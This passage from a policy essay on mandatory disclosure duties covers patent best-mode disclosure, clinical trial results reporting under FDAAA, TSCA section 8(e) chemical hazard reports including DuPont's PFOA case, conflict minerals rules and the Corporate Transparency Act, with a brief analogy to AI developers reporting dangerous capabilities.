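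Petherbridge and Rantanen were more worried about patents packed closely together. An applicant cannot patent something that public knowledge would have made obvious to a skilled person. A published best mode therefore prevents later patents on that method and on similar methods it makes obvious. If Markham's chemist reveals that water improves her process, a skilled reader may see that steam could work too, in which case nobody can patent the use of steam. If she doesn't disclose the water, both remain available for later patents. Petherbridge and Rantanen compare patent law to a sponge, in which the bubbles are patents and the material between them is free for anyone to use, and best mode disclosures keep the bubbles further apart.

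Overlapping patents on a product are harder for a competitor to get past than a single patent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a court has a 40 percent chance of striking down any one patent. An owner with one patent has a 60 percent chance of keeping some protection. With three patents, if the rulings are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. Real patents on the same product often share weaknesses, so the actual gain would be smaller.

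Applicants also have reasons to disclose that don't depend on the penalty. Vacca points out that publishing the best mode prevents anyone else from patenting it later, which is useful to a company that fears a rival will find the same method. Describing it also lets the applicant fall back on a narrower claim if a court rejects the broad one. These reasons are weakest when the method is hard to discover from the finished product, because competitors are then less likely to find it soon. But that is also when the public most needs the inventor to disclose it.

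The legal scholars published these predictions within about a year of the Act, so they had no later data to test them on. In 2016 Wegner quoted a dozen commentators on whether the requirement still had any force, but gave no figures on whether patents had become less informative. The effect of section 15 on disclosure and trade secrecy therefore remains a matter of argument in this literature, and it would be hard to measure. A researcher could compare American and foreign applications from before and after 2011, counting details such as named materials, temperatures and worked examples. But in 2011 *Therasense* also changed what applicants had reason to send the patent office, and the new filing rules of 2013 changed when they applied. Even a clear fall in detail would not show that inventors were hiding their best methods, because some may have had less to report, and the researcher would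 need to see their notebooks to tell the difference.

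## Clinical trial results: penalties that regulators rarely use

Anyone can check on a public website whether a drug company has published the results of a clinical trial, whereas a challenger needs to see an inventor's notebooks to prove that he hid his best mode. American law also allows large daily fines for withholding trial results, but by November 2026 the agency in charge had never imposed one.

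The duty comes from section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). It covers most trials with some connection to the United States that test an FDA-regulated drug or medical device, but not phase 1 trials, which are usually small early tests of safety, or small feasibility studies of devices. The party responsible for a trial is usually its sponsor, the organization or person in control of it. That party must register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

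The sponsor must then submit a summary of the results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. Some sponsors can get a certificate of delay, for example if the FDA has not yet approved the product. If a sponsor misses the deadline without a certificate, the FDA can fine it more than $10,000 a day for each trial.

### Why results go missing

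Companies can lose a lot of money when a trial goes badly. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over suppressing results on the antidepressant Paxil, which had increased suicidal thoughts in children. Merck and Pfizer later faced criticism for withholding evidence that a group of painkillers, including Vioxx, raised the risk of heart disease.

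Suppose a company runs five trials of a drug, and two show a benefit while three show none. If it publishes only the two favorable trials, a doctor who reads everything available will see a drug that worked every time. A systematic review, the usual remedy for weak evidence, doesn't help, because combining the published trials makes the estimate more precise but still leaves out the unfavorable ones.

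Many results go missing without anyone meaning to hide them. TranspariMED, a campaign group, argues in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026) that deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, where writing up a failed treatment does little for a researcher's career. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, write that in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who should report. Some sponsors have gone out of business. Missing results leave a gap in the evidence whatever the reason, but the reason matters to an enforcer because a sponsor that forgot to report may need only a reminder.

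### How outsiders find missed deadlines

A sponsor registers a trial near its start, before anyone knows the results, so it cannot later deny that a disappointing trial took place. The registry also gives the completion date and shows whether the sponsor has submitted results, so outsiders can find most missed deadlines. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford does this on its FDAAA TrialsTracker website, launched in 2018.

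According to *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, the institute's software identifies which registered trials the law covers and sets each one's deadline a year after its primary completion date. It then allows 30 more days for administrative delays, and two more years if the sponsor has a certificate of delay. If there are still no results, the website lists the trial as overdue, with the sponsor's name and the largest fine the FDA could have imposed.

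For example, if a trial reached primary completion on March 1, 2024, its results were due by March 1, 2025, and the tracker would start counting fines on March 31. After 365 days at the tracker's rate of $11,569 a day, the total would be about $4.2 million. This is an upper limit, because a sponsor must first receive 30 days' notice, and the tracker counts fines as if the FDA gave that notice as soon as the deadline passed.

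The hardest step is deciding which trials the law covers. The registry's managers know, but they don't publish the answer, so the institute infers it from other entries. Outsiders also cannot see whether a trial is part of a confidential FDA application, which sometimes determines whether the law covers it. The tracker omits unregistered trials and does not check whether the results sponsors post are accurate.

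### How many sponsors comply

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), by the tracker's creators, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, applied this approach to the whole registry as it stood on September 16, 2019. Of 316,342 trials, it identified 4,209 whose results were due, leaving out trials where missing information made this unclear. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 (40.9 percent), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523, more than a third.

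Companies were more likely than universities and other non-commercial sponsors to report on time. Their odds were about three times as high after adjustment for other differences between the trials. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. This fits Wicks and Clissold's view that reporting depends heavily on having staff and procedures for it. However, an overdue company trial was more likely than an overdue non-commercial one to stay unreported. Some of those companies may have been hiding bad results, but the same pattern would appear if well-run companies had already reported and most of the overdue trials belonged to disorganized or defunct ones.

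US government agencies had the worst record, reporting only 31.4 percent of their own trials on time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helps run ClinicalTrials.gov, also failed to make the researchers it funds report their results. The health department's inspector general audited all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. According to *HHS inspector general* in Endpoints News, researchers submitted results on time for 35 trials, late for 12 and not at all for 25. NIH could have refused new grants to those who hadn't reported, but the inspector general found in *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results...* that NIH took little action and kept funding their research. NIH agreed to improve, and in March 2023 the inspector general marked its recommendations as implemented and closed them.

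More recent figures are somewhat better. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 percent of the trials that were very likely to fall under the law and past their deadline. TranspariMED reports a lower figure from the Oxford tracker, 21.5 percent, and attributes the uncertainty to how hard it is to tell which trials the law covers. In the 2019 data the comparable share was 36 percent. Part of the improvement may reflect the passage of time, since a trial reported three years late no longer counts as missing.

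In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. This average does not show how many results arrived on time, because a few very late results can raise it considerably and some of the delays may have been lawful.

### Ten years without a final rule

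Enforcement was slow to begin partly because the government took so long to explain the law. The Department of Health and Human Services published its final rule, which specified the trials covered, in late 2016. Results from the first trials under the rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed the law. In the meantime, researchers measuring compliance had to guess which trials to count. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and August 2012 and seemed likely to be covered. Sponsors had reported results for only 13.4 percent of them within a year, although DeVito and colleagues point out that the sample included trials the law did not cover.

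The final rule also exempted sponsors from posting a trial's results if the trial had finished before the rule took effect and the FDA approved the product only afterwards. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, and Peter Lurie, president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, wanted the data and sued the department. In *Seife v. U.S. Department of Health* (2020), a federal judge in New York held that the department had misread the law and that sponsors owed the missing results. *The Lost Decade*, an article on the ruling, estimated that it could make data from hundreds of trials public.

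In their complaint, available from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), Seife and Lurie also sought an order forcing the government to issue a notice for every trial whose sponsor had broken the law, but they did not get it. Wicks and Clissold (2020), in *Court Determines That Decades Worth of Missing Data Must Be Published on ClinicalTrials.gov*, conclude that enforcement still depended on the FDA's discretion. The ruling therefore gave many sponsors a new obligation without making the FDA any more likely to punish them for ignoring it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the Oxford tracker had not yet added the trials affected by the ruling, so at first sponsors did not face public criticism either.

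### Letters instead of fines

The FDA usually begins with a letter called a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance, which identifies a possible breach and asks the sponsor to correct it. In one such letter, the FDA warned of fines, an injunction and criminal prosecution. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency can send a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to comply. The agency can impose a fine only after that.

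The FDA rarely follows a Pre-Notice with a formal notice. It issued guidance on penalties in August 2020 and sent its first formal notice, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*. Wicks and Clissold count 232 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2026, but only eight formal notices. In October 2026, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

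The FDA's page *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists its formal notices, with a column for the amount of each fine. That column was empty in July 2026, and TranspariMED was still reporting no fines in November. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. Violations are likely to be detected and the potential fines are large, but enforcement is so unlikely that the expected fine is close to zero.

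### What the trackers changed

Public tracking gave campaigners evidence to use against both the sponsors and the FDA. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the agency to publish its Pre-Notices and start imposing fines. As Citeline reports in *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish the letters but refused to commit to fines, again citing its discretion.

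Campaigners have also tried to shame sponsors directly. UAEM used the Oxford tracker to choose 39 sponsors with poor records and urged them to report. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026. Several improved noticeably, while others stayed the same or got worse. The analysis had no comparison group, so this small gain may have had other causes. The tracker's early record is no more encouraging, since the share of trials reported on time stopped rising in July 2018, the year the tracker launched.

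A tracker probably works best on sponsors who want to comply but have forgotten a deadline. A university can look itself up, find the overdue trial and ask the researcher for the results. A company that is hiding evidence of harm already knows it is late, and may well prefer being listed as overdue on an Oxford website to news coverage of its drug's harms.

### Do warnings work?

The FDA told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it wanted "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action", and that it focused on higher-risk trials, trials important to public health and sponsors that had broken the rules before. There are good reasons to start with a letter. If most sponsors have merely been careless, a reminder can get the results published sooner than a legal dispute. To impose a fine, the agency must also establish that the law covers the trial, which can mean searching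 each trial's files.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The agency told *Undark* magazine, which TranspariMED quotes, that automated email would achieve more with its existing resources than reviewing cases one by one. TranspariMED had recommended this approach. Its founder, Till Bruckner, says similar reminders from European regulators have often been highly effective, and he expects the FDA's to produce hundreds of missing results.

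The FDA's list shows a response letter in six of the eight formal cases, between three and a half and ten months after the notice. One of the other two notices dates only from January 2026. This suggests that recipients take formal notices seriously, although a response letter does not prove that the results are complete. The evidence on the FDA's earlier letters, the Pre-Notices, is limited. There is only one formal notice for every 29 Pre-Notices, which could mean that nearly all recipients complied or, equally, that the FDA dropped many of the cases. Wicks and Clissold's figures do not show how many recipients went on to report.

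Before 2026, the FDA sent far too few letters to deal with most breaches, even if every letter worked. It sent about 18 Pre-Notices a year, while DeVito and colleagues found 2,487 breaches in less than two years. A sponsor also loses little by waiting for a letter, because the FDA takes any correction made after a warning into account when it considers a fine. A company with an unfavorable result can therefore withhold it, probably hear nothing, and publish it if a formal notice arrives, by which time doctors may have been prescribing the drug for years.

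The mass email makes the agency more likely to contact a late sponsor, but not to fine one. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University who represented Seife and Lurie and led the campaign for fines, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to start imposing fines. A few well-publicized fines against large sponsors with clearly overdue trials would require little of the file-by-file work that the agency says it cannot afford, and would give other sponsors a reason to report before receiving a letter.

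## Chemical hazards: the duty to report known risks to the regulator

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required American chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn that one of their products may be seriously dangerous. The duty applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, they must inform EPA immediately, unless they know that the agency already has the information.

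Congress did not trust the chemical industry to report risks voluntarily. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson, 1994) traces the reporting duty to evidence that asbestos companies had kept the health effects of their product secret. Congress was also thinking of kepone, an insecticide that reached the Chesapeake Bay in large quantities and severely damaged aquatic life before anyone gave notice of the release.

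A duty to report an AI model's dangerous capabilities would work in much the same way. Like a chemical company, an AI developer would run the tests, hold the results and decide whether they are serious enough to report. The duty arises from what the company knows, so it can apply before anyone has been hurt, whereas a duty to report incidents applies only once something has gone wrong.

Outsiders also have difficulty catching a breach, because no registry like ClinicalTrials.gov records most toxicology studies. Section 8(d) of the Act is a partial substitute, but it applies only to chemicals that EPA has listed. According to Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson, a company that starts a study of a listed chemical must tell EPA within 30 days, before it knows the result. For other chemicals, EPA may never learn that a study exists unless the company reports it.

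### No general duty to test

EPA states in its published answers to common questions that Section 8(e) does not require companies to search for information about hazards, although they count as knowing whatever a prudent person in their position could be expected to know. Deliberately avoiding information does not excuse a failure to report. A manager therefore can't escape the duty by leaving a laboratory's report unopened, but can decide not to commission the study.

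Another part of the Act lets EPA require tests, but for decades it was hard to use. Congress's audit office, GAO (2005), explained that EPA first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that companies made it in large quantities and people might be heavily exposed to it. By then, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. In 1998, EPA looked for basic safety data on 2,863 chemicals produced or imported in large volumes and found none for 43 percent. Congress made it easier for EPA to order tests in 2016, but section 8(e), like the lead-paint rule, still gives companies a reason not to investigate risks.

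### Who decides what is serious

EPA tells companies to consider how serious an effect is and how likely it is to occur, which depends largely on how many people come into contact with the chemical. The more serious the effect, the less exposure matters, so evidence of cancer or birth defects is reportable even if the chemical has never left the laboratory. Skin irritation may not be reportable if hardly anyone touches the chemical.

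In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), EPA complained that some companies were "wrongly discounting" serious findings after weighing all the evidence. The duty to report applies to information that supports a conclusion of substantial risk, even if it doesn't prove one. If a new study finds tumors in rats, the company must send it in and let EPA weigh the evidence, even if three earlier studies of the same chemical found none and a company toxicologist reasonably concludes that the chemical probably doesn't cause cancer. Otherwise, the company's own employees would decide whether a finding counts, when the company would lose sales if it did.

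Employees have some reason to resist pressure to keep quiet. Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson note that EPA considers officers and employees personally liable if they could appreciate what the information meant. They can discharge that liability by passing the information on through the company's internal reporting procedure, if it has one. A toxicologist who submits her concern this way protects herself and may also create a record that the company knew.

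Disagreements over how serious a risk was rarely reached a judge. National Law Review describes a 2015 ruling involving Elementis Chromium as perhaps the first reported decision to examine liability under section 8(e) at length, 38 years after the duty took effect. An EPA administrative judge had fined the company $2,571,800 for not reporting a 2002 study of the health effects of hexavalent chromium. In the 2015 ruling, EPA's appeals board reversed that decision because the study was not reportable under the agency's guidance. If EPA's enforcement staff and its appeals board could read the same guidance differently, some companies must have misread it in good faith.

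### An amnesty for old studies

By 1991, EPA wanted to collect the studies that companies should already have sent. Companies told the agency that its large fines discouraged them from searching their files, because reporting an old study would prove their own violation. EPA responded with a one-time offer, the Compliance Audit Program.

A company that joined agreed to audit its files and pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA gave up any further civil penalties for reporting those studies late. A company with only animal studies reached the limit at its 167th and paid nothing for any beyond that, so companies with the most overdue studies had the most to gain from joining.

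EPA added terms to discourage companies from holding studies back. A company official had to certify that the final report was true and complete. If EPA later found a reportable study that the company had left out, the company would face the ordinary penalties for it. Companies also had to accept that each study they submitted counted as a violation, which EPA could hold against them if they broke the duty again. The agency warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

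About 125 companies registered and sent in thousands of studies, according to Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson. Even 2,000 studies would average 16 per company. At the time, EPA interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, so each study should have arrived within about three weeks of the company obtaining it. EPA had settled with 123 companies by 1996.

These figures show that companies had widely failed to report, but not that they had deliberately hidden thousands of dangers. Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson, who wrote for lawyers advising the industry, say that EPA and companies had understood the reporting rules differently. EPA insisted that it had never changed its interpretation. Even so, the industry's trade association had to send it case studies to find out how the rules applied, and participants submitted more questions in December 1991. The program also encouraged companies to include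 doubtful cases, because paying an extra $6,000 could protect them from a much larger fine. But it could reveal only the breaches that participants chose to admit, so the true number may have been higher.

The limit on penalties probably mattered a great deal. In a separate settlement that also limited its liability, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard submitted nine reports under section 8(e). EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* estimates that each would otherwise have led to a million-dollar enforcement action. Without such a limit, a company in that position would have had a strong reason not to look for unreported risks.

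EPA's ordinary penalty policy also favoured companies that came forward. Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson explain that when a company disclosed a breach, EPA usually treated it as a late report rather than a failure to report, which cut the fine significantly. This gave a company that had missed a deadline a reason to confess, avoiding the problem that follows from Stigler's argument about excessive punishment. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2026) tells clients that, for a wide variety of breaches of the Act, EPA can still waive up to 100 percent of the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation.

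### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont did not disclose through the audit program what it knew about PFOA, a synthetic chemical it used to make Teflon and similar materials at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981, DuPont had blood test results showing that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. It later found the chemical in local drinking water. EPA also accused the company of withholding studies of possible birth defects, according to Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*.

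EPA learned much of this from Robert Bilott, the lawyer for Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer who sued DuPont in 1999 over the deaths of his cattle. Bilott obtained the company's internal documents through discovery, the same procedure that accused patent infringers used to look for a hidden best mode. He sent the evidence to EPA in 2001, twenty years after the blood tests. If Tennant's cattle had not died, the documents might have stayed in DuPont's files for much longer.

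EPA filed complaints against DuPont in July and December 2004. EPA's *2004 Complaints and 2005 Prehearing Exchange for E.I. DuPont de Nemours* notes that four of the eight counts DuPont eventually settled concerned information the agency obtained after it had begun its action. Enforcing the duty made it easier to detect other breaches. The opposite happened with best mode, where removing the penalty also removed the main reason to look for evidence.

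In the December 2005 settlement, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine, which EPA (2005) announced as the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any environmental law. Seven of the eight counts fell under section 8(e) and covered information DuPont had obtained between 1981 and 2004. The company also agreed to spend $5 million studying whether nine of its products break down into PFOA, and $1.25 million on chemistry teaching in local schools. It admitted no liability. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that researchers had by then found PFOA in the blood of 95 percent of the Americans they tested.

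The $16.5 million settlement comes to less than $700,000 for each year since 1981. Nathaniel Rich wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that it was less than 2 percent of DuPont's profits from PFOA in 2005. DuPont's gain from silence was only what reporting would have cost it in lawsuits, lost customers or new restrictions, because it could have reported what it knew and gone on selling Teflon. But if a report in 1981 would have reduced its PFOA profits by even a few percent for a few years, staying silent and paying the fine was cheaper than reporting, even if DuPont had been certain EPA would catch it.

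The record fine did not lead to steady enforcement either. In 2010, EPA's inspector general reviewed how the agency was carrying out the Act. The Environmental Defense Fund summed up the findings by saying enforcement was "virtually nonexistent".

### What happened to the reports

DuPont did report the hazards of GenX, the chemical that replaced PFOA. It sent EPA 16 reports on GenX under section 8(e) between 2006 and 2013, including studies in which laboratory animals developed cancer and reproductive problems. The timing suggests that the fine made DuPont more careful, although the company may have reported these studies anyway.

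EPA did little with DuPont's GenX studies. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) recounts that the studies were in ChemView, EPA's public database, but the agency appeared unaware of them when the outlet wrote about them in 2016. An EPA employee said of such reports at the time, "A lot of them do just get filed away." In October 2021, EPA published an assessment that found GenX very toxic, based largely on the studies DuPont had sent years earlier. In the meantime, GenX had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. Although DuPont disclosed what it knew about GenX after hiding what it knew about PFOA, for years the public was no better protected from GenX than it had been from PFOA.

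Later reports were even harder to find. EPA posted 481 of them on ChemView in 2017 and 569 in 2018. By November 2021 it had received at least 1,240 more but posted only one of those. The agency told The Intercept that it lacked the staff and contractors for "a very manual process". In Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021), it said that the employee who updated the website had retired and that no law required EPA to keep the site current. Some of the staff who had entered the reports had also moved in 2019 to work on an online tool that lets companies track their applications for new chemicals.

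Eve Gartner, an environmental lawyer, suspected that the industry had lobbied for the change, but The Intercept produced no direct evidence, and the lack of staff is enough to explain the change. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents government whistleblowers, sued for the missing reports on January 4, 2022. Three weeks later, the agency began publishing them again (EPA, 2022).

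Accounts differ on how much EPA's own scientists used the reports. Two of the scientists told The Intercept anonymously that the reports went into a "black hole", an internal database that was hard to search, and that nobody evaluated them. EPA denied this and said its staff reviewed every report.

EPA staff spend 3,963 hours a year on the reports and a few voluntary notices, roughly the work of two full-time employees, according to the *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* that the agency filed in 2026 to renew its authority to collect the reports. EPA received an average of 552 reports a year from 2022 to 2024, from about 35 companies and other filers. It estimates that a company spends about 50 hours deciding whether to report and preparing the submission, and that EPA staff spend 7.1 hours on each electronic submission.

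That is enough time to read the reports, but not to investigate many of them. EPA says its initial screening is not a risk assessment and does not consider other data on the same chemical. The screening is meant to pick out cases for closer study, so a report is useful only if someone has time to do that study. Section 8(e) sets a deadline for the company to report but none for EPA.

### Reports without a chemical's name

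A published report may also leave out the most important fact, the name of the chemical. Companies can claim that parts of a report are confidential business information, and for decades they routinely used such claims to remove the name. A reader could then learn that some substance caused tumors in rats without learning which one. *Decades of Out of Control CBI*, a document submitted to the Vermont legislature in 2025, cites an earlier review of confidentiality claims and reports that 80 percent of the section 8(e) submissions with such claims treated the chemical's identity as confidential.

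Some secrecy is reasonable, because the identity of a new compound can tell a competitor what a company is developing. But the Environmental Defense Fund points out that a confidentiality claim costs a company almost nothing, while handling and protecting the information is expensive for EPA. In 2010, the agency said it would start reviewing these claims and publish the chemical's name when a claim was not legitimate. The industry objected that this would violate its intellectual property rights. A company that claims confidentiality must now also supply a version of its report that EPA can publish.

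EPA can still act on a confidential report because it sees the full text. But when EPA is slow, confidentiality stops workers, customers and independent scientists from acting themselves. The Intercept's reporters could find the GenX studies because they were public. If DuPont's reports had left out the chemical's name, the reporters could not have connected the studies to the chemical in North Carolina's water.

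### Vague triggers and trivial reports

Companies complain that "substantial risk" is too vague and that the uncertainty produces unnecessary reports. A company that is unsure will report, because wrongly staying silent risks a large fine, while reporting too much takes only some staff time. If every company does this, EPA's few reviewers receive many minor findings and may overlook a serious one. Patent applicants did much the same before *Therasense*, sending examiners every reference they could find to avoid being accused of deceit.

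Some evidence supports the complaint. EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting* (2015) says that misunderstandings have led companies to miss required reports and to send unnecessary ones. Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson found EPA's guidance on allergic skin reactions vague and hard to apply. EPA tried to clarify the rules in 2003, when it revised what companies had to report and extended the deadline to 30 days. It then left its guidance largely unchanged for two decades. When EPA consulted companies before its 2026 filing, 3M said that parts of the guidance were confusing or out of date. It is unclear, for example, how companies should treat results from newer methods of testing chemicals. EPA agreed and promised a draft of new guidance in 2026.

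The complaint doesn't explain the worst failures, though. The GenX studies and the evidence that a chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby were not borderline cases. A national regulator can also manage 552 reports a year. EPA has not published figures on how many are trivial, so nobody can say how much of reviewers' time the trivial ones waste.

A more precise trigger would help in some cases. For tests in which the only effect is death, EPA gives companies a numerical scale that shows which results to report. For cancer, it tells them to report any statistically or biologically significant increase in tumors, whatever they think of the finding. Rules like these make it harder for a company to convince itself that it need not report a result, and they also show which results it can safely leave out. But they work only for harms that EPA has anticipated. The agency still needs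 the general duty, because without it a company could discover a new kind of harm and lawfully say nothing.

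## Conflict minerals and company ownership: duties narrowed by courts and agencies

Chemical companies have to report the hazards they know about, which gives them a reason not to look for others. Congress avoided this weakness in Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. It requires listed companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or its neighbours, and to publish what they find. A court later struck down part of this duty, and the regulator's staff said they would not seek to enforce another.

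The minerals are tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, which are used in laptops, phones and many other products. Some armed groups in the region support themselves by selling or taxing them. Section 1502 doesn't ban companies from buying these minerals. Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers its purchases supported the conflict faces no sanction and only has to report it. Any punishment would have to come from customers and investors.

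The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, set out the steps in a 2012 rule. A company that needs one of the minerals for its products must first make a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin, often by sending questionnaires to its suppliers. If the answers suggest that the minerals may come from the Congo region, the company must carry out due diligence by tracing them back through the smelters, and describe the search in a longer report. If a product did not pass, the company also had to describe it as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

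### Compelled to confess

The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, sued the SEC. It argued, among other things, that the label violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power both to silence people and to make them speak.

Courts apply a relaxed test to some statements that governments require businesses to make. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a government can generally make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

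In April 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld most of the SEC's rule but struck down the label. It refused to apply *Zauderer*'s relaxed test, which it thought covered only disclosures that prevent deception. Three months later the full court rejected that limit in *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*, a case about country-of-origin labels on meat. The D.C. Circuit (2015) therefore reheard the minerals case, and in August 2015 two of the three judges reached the same result for a different reason. They held that *Zauderer* applied only to advertising and labels at the point of sale, not to reports to investors. Beveridge & Diamond's *DC Circuit Reaffirms that Disclosure Requirement Violates First Amendment* adds that the court did not think the label would materially help reduce conflict in central Africa.

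The SEC argued that the label "DRC conflict free" was a statement of fact because its rule defined the term. The majority replied that a government could then force companies to use any phrase it liked by supplying a factual definition. It compared the label to making a company "confess blood on its hands", as quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *SEC's Conflict Minerals Rule Still Unconstitutional, Says D.C. Circuit*. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, arguing that the label was factual because investors could read the definition and companies could add their own explanation. He added that securities law already makes companies disclose a great deal about their products.

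The majority had the better argument about this phrase. A company that had tried and failed to trace its tin would eventually have had to use the same words as one that knew it was buying from a militia, and few readers would have looked up the definition. But the majority limited *Zauderer* much more than it needed to. It could have struck down the phrase as misleading without casting doubt on factual disclosures outside advertising.

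### The SEC staff's statement

The ruling left intact the duties to inquire, carry out due diligence and file a report. But in April 2017, the SEC's corporate finance staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that described only their initial inquiry. The SEC's acting chairman, Michael Piwowar, explained that due diligence served mainly to support the label the court had struck down. This was a weak reason for not enforcing the due diligence requirement, because a report on where a company's gold came from is useful to investors whether or not it ends with a label.

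The statement left the rule unchanged but told companies that the chance of enforcement was close to zero for the most demanding part of the duty. It doesn't bind the commissioners, and staff can withdraw it much more easily than the agency can change a rule. But in May 2026, Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) still advised companies that the relief applied to certain due diligence provisions. Companies still had to make a good-faith inquiry into the country of origin.

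Many companies have continued their due diligence anyway. Mining Weekly's *Some US companies still failing to meet conflict minerals rules, GAO says* notes that manufacturers are under pressure to show that they buy metals responsibly, which doesn't depend on the SEC. The SEC originally estimated that the rule could affect about 6,000 companies, but 1,321 filed in 2014 and 1,005 in 2022. Some of the companies that didn't file may have had nothing to report, but outsiders can't easily tell them from companies that ignored the rule.

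### Companies that could not find out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews samples of the filings. GAO (2016) estimated that 67 percent of the companies that carried out due diligence for their 2015 filings could not confirm where their minerals came from, and about 97 percent could not tell whether the minerals had financed or benefited armed groups. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* reports that 53 percent could not determine the origin in 2022, and GAO put the share at 62 percent in 2023. The 2023 figure comes from a sample of 100 companies, not all of which carried out due diligence, so it could be off by ten percentage points or more. The increase therefore does not establish that tracing got worse.

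Most companies were already failing to find out where their minerals came from before the SEC staff's 2017 statement relaxed enforcement, so the statement can't be the main cause. The supply chains are hard to trace. International Trade Today (2024) reports GAO's explanation that gold is especially hard to trace because it isn't mixed with rocks that can be tested for origin, and smugglers generally take it out of Congo before selling it.

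Section 1502 required companies to investigate where their minerals came from, but it had to let them report that they could not determine the origin. A reader of such a filing can't easily tell whether the company searched thoroughly or gave up after sending a few questionnaires.

### How Treasury exempted American companies

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, requires companies to report who owns or controls them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury that keeps the reports in a database. Criminals use shell companies to hide money, and investigators often can't find out who owns them. Most existing companies had to report by January 1, 2025.

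A federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide four weeks before that deadline, and a second Texas judge did the same in January 2025. Courts had lifted the last nationwide order by February 18, and FinCEN gave most companies until March 21 to file. On March 2 the Treasury, under a new administration, announced that it would not enforce the Act against American companies or citizens. Later that month it exempted them by regulation.

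The Corporate Transparency Act exempts 23 kinds of organisation and lets the Treasury secretary exempt others. To do so, the secretary must find that reports from a class of companies would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" in fighting crime, and the attorney general and the homeland security secretary must agree in writing. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) used this power to exempt every company formed in the United States. According to Wiley Rein's *FinCEN Guts Corporate Transparency Act*, FinCEN's estimates imply that the number of companies required to report fell from roughly 32 million to just under 12,000.

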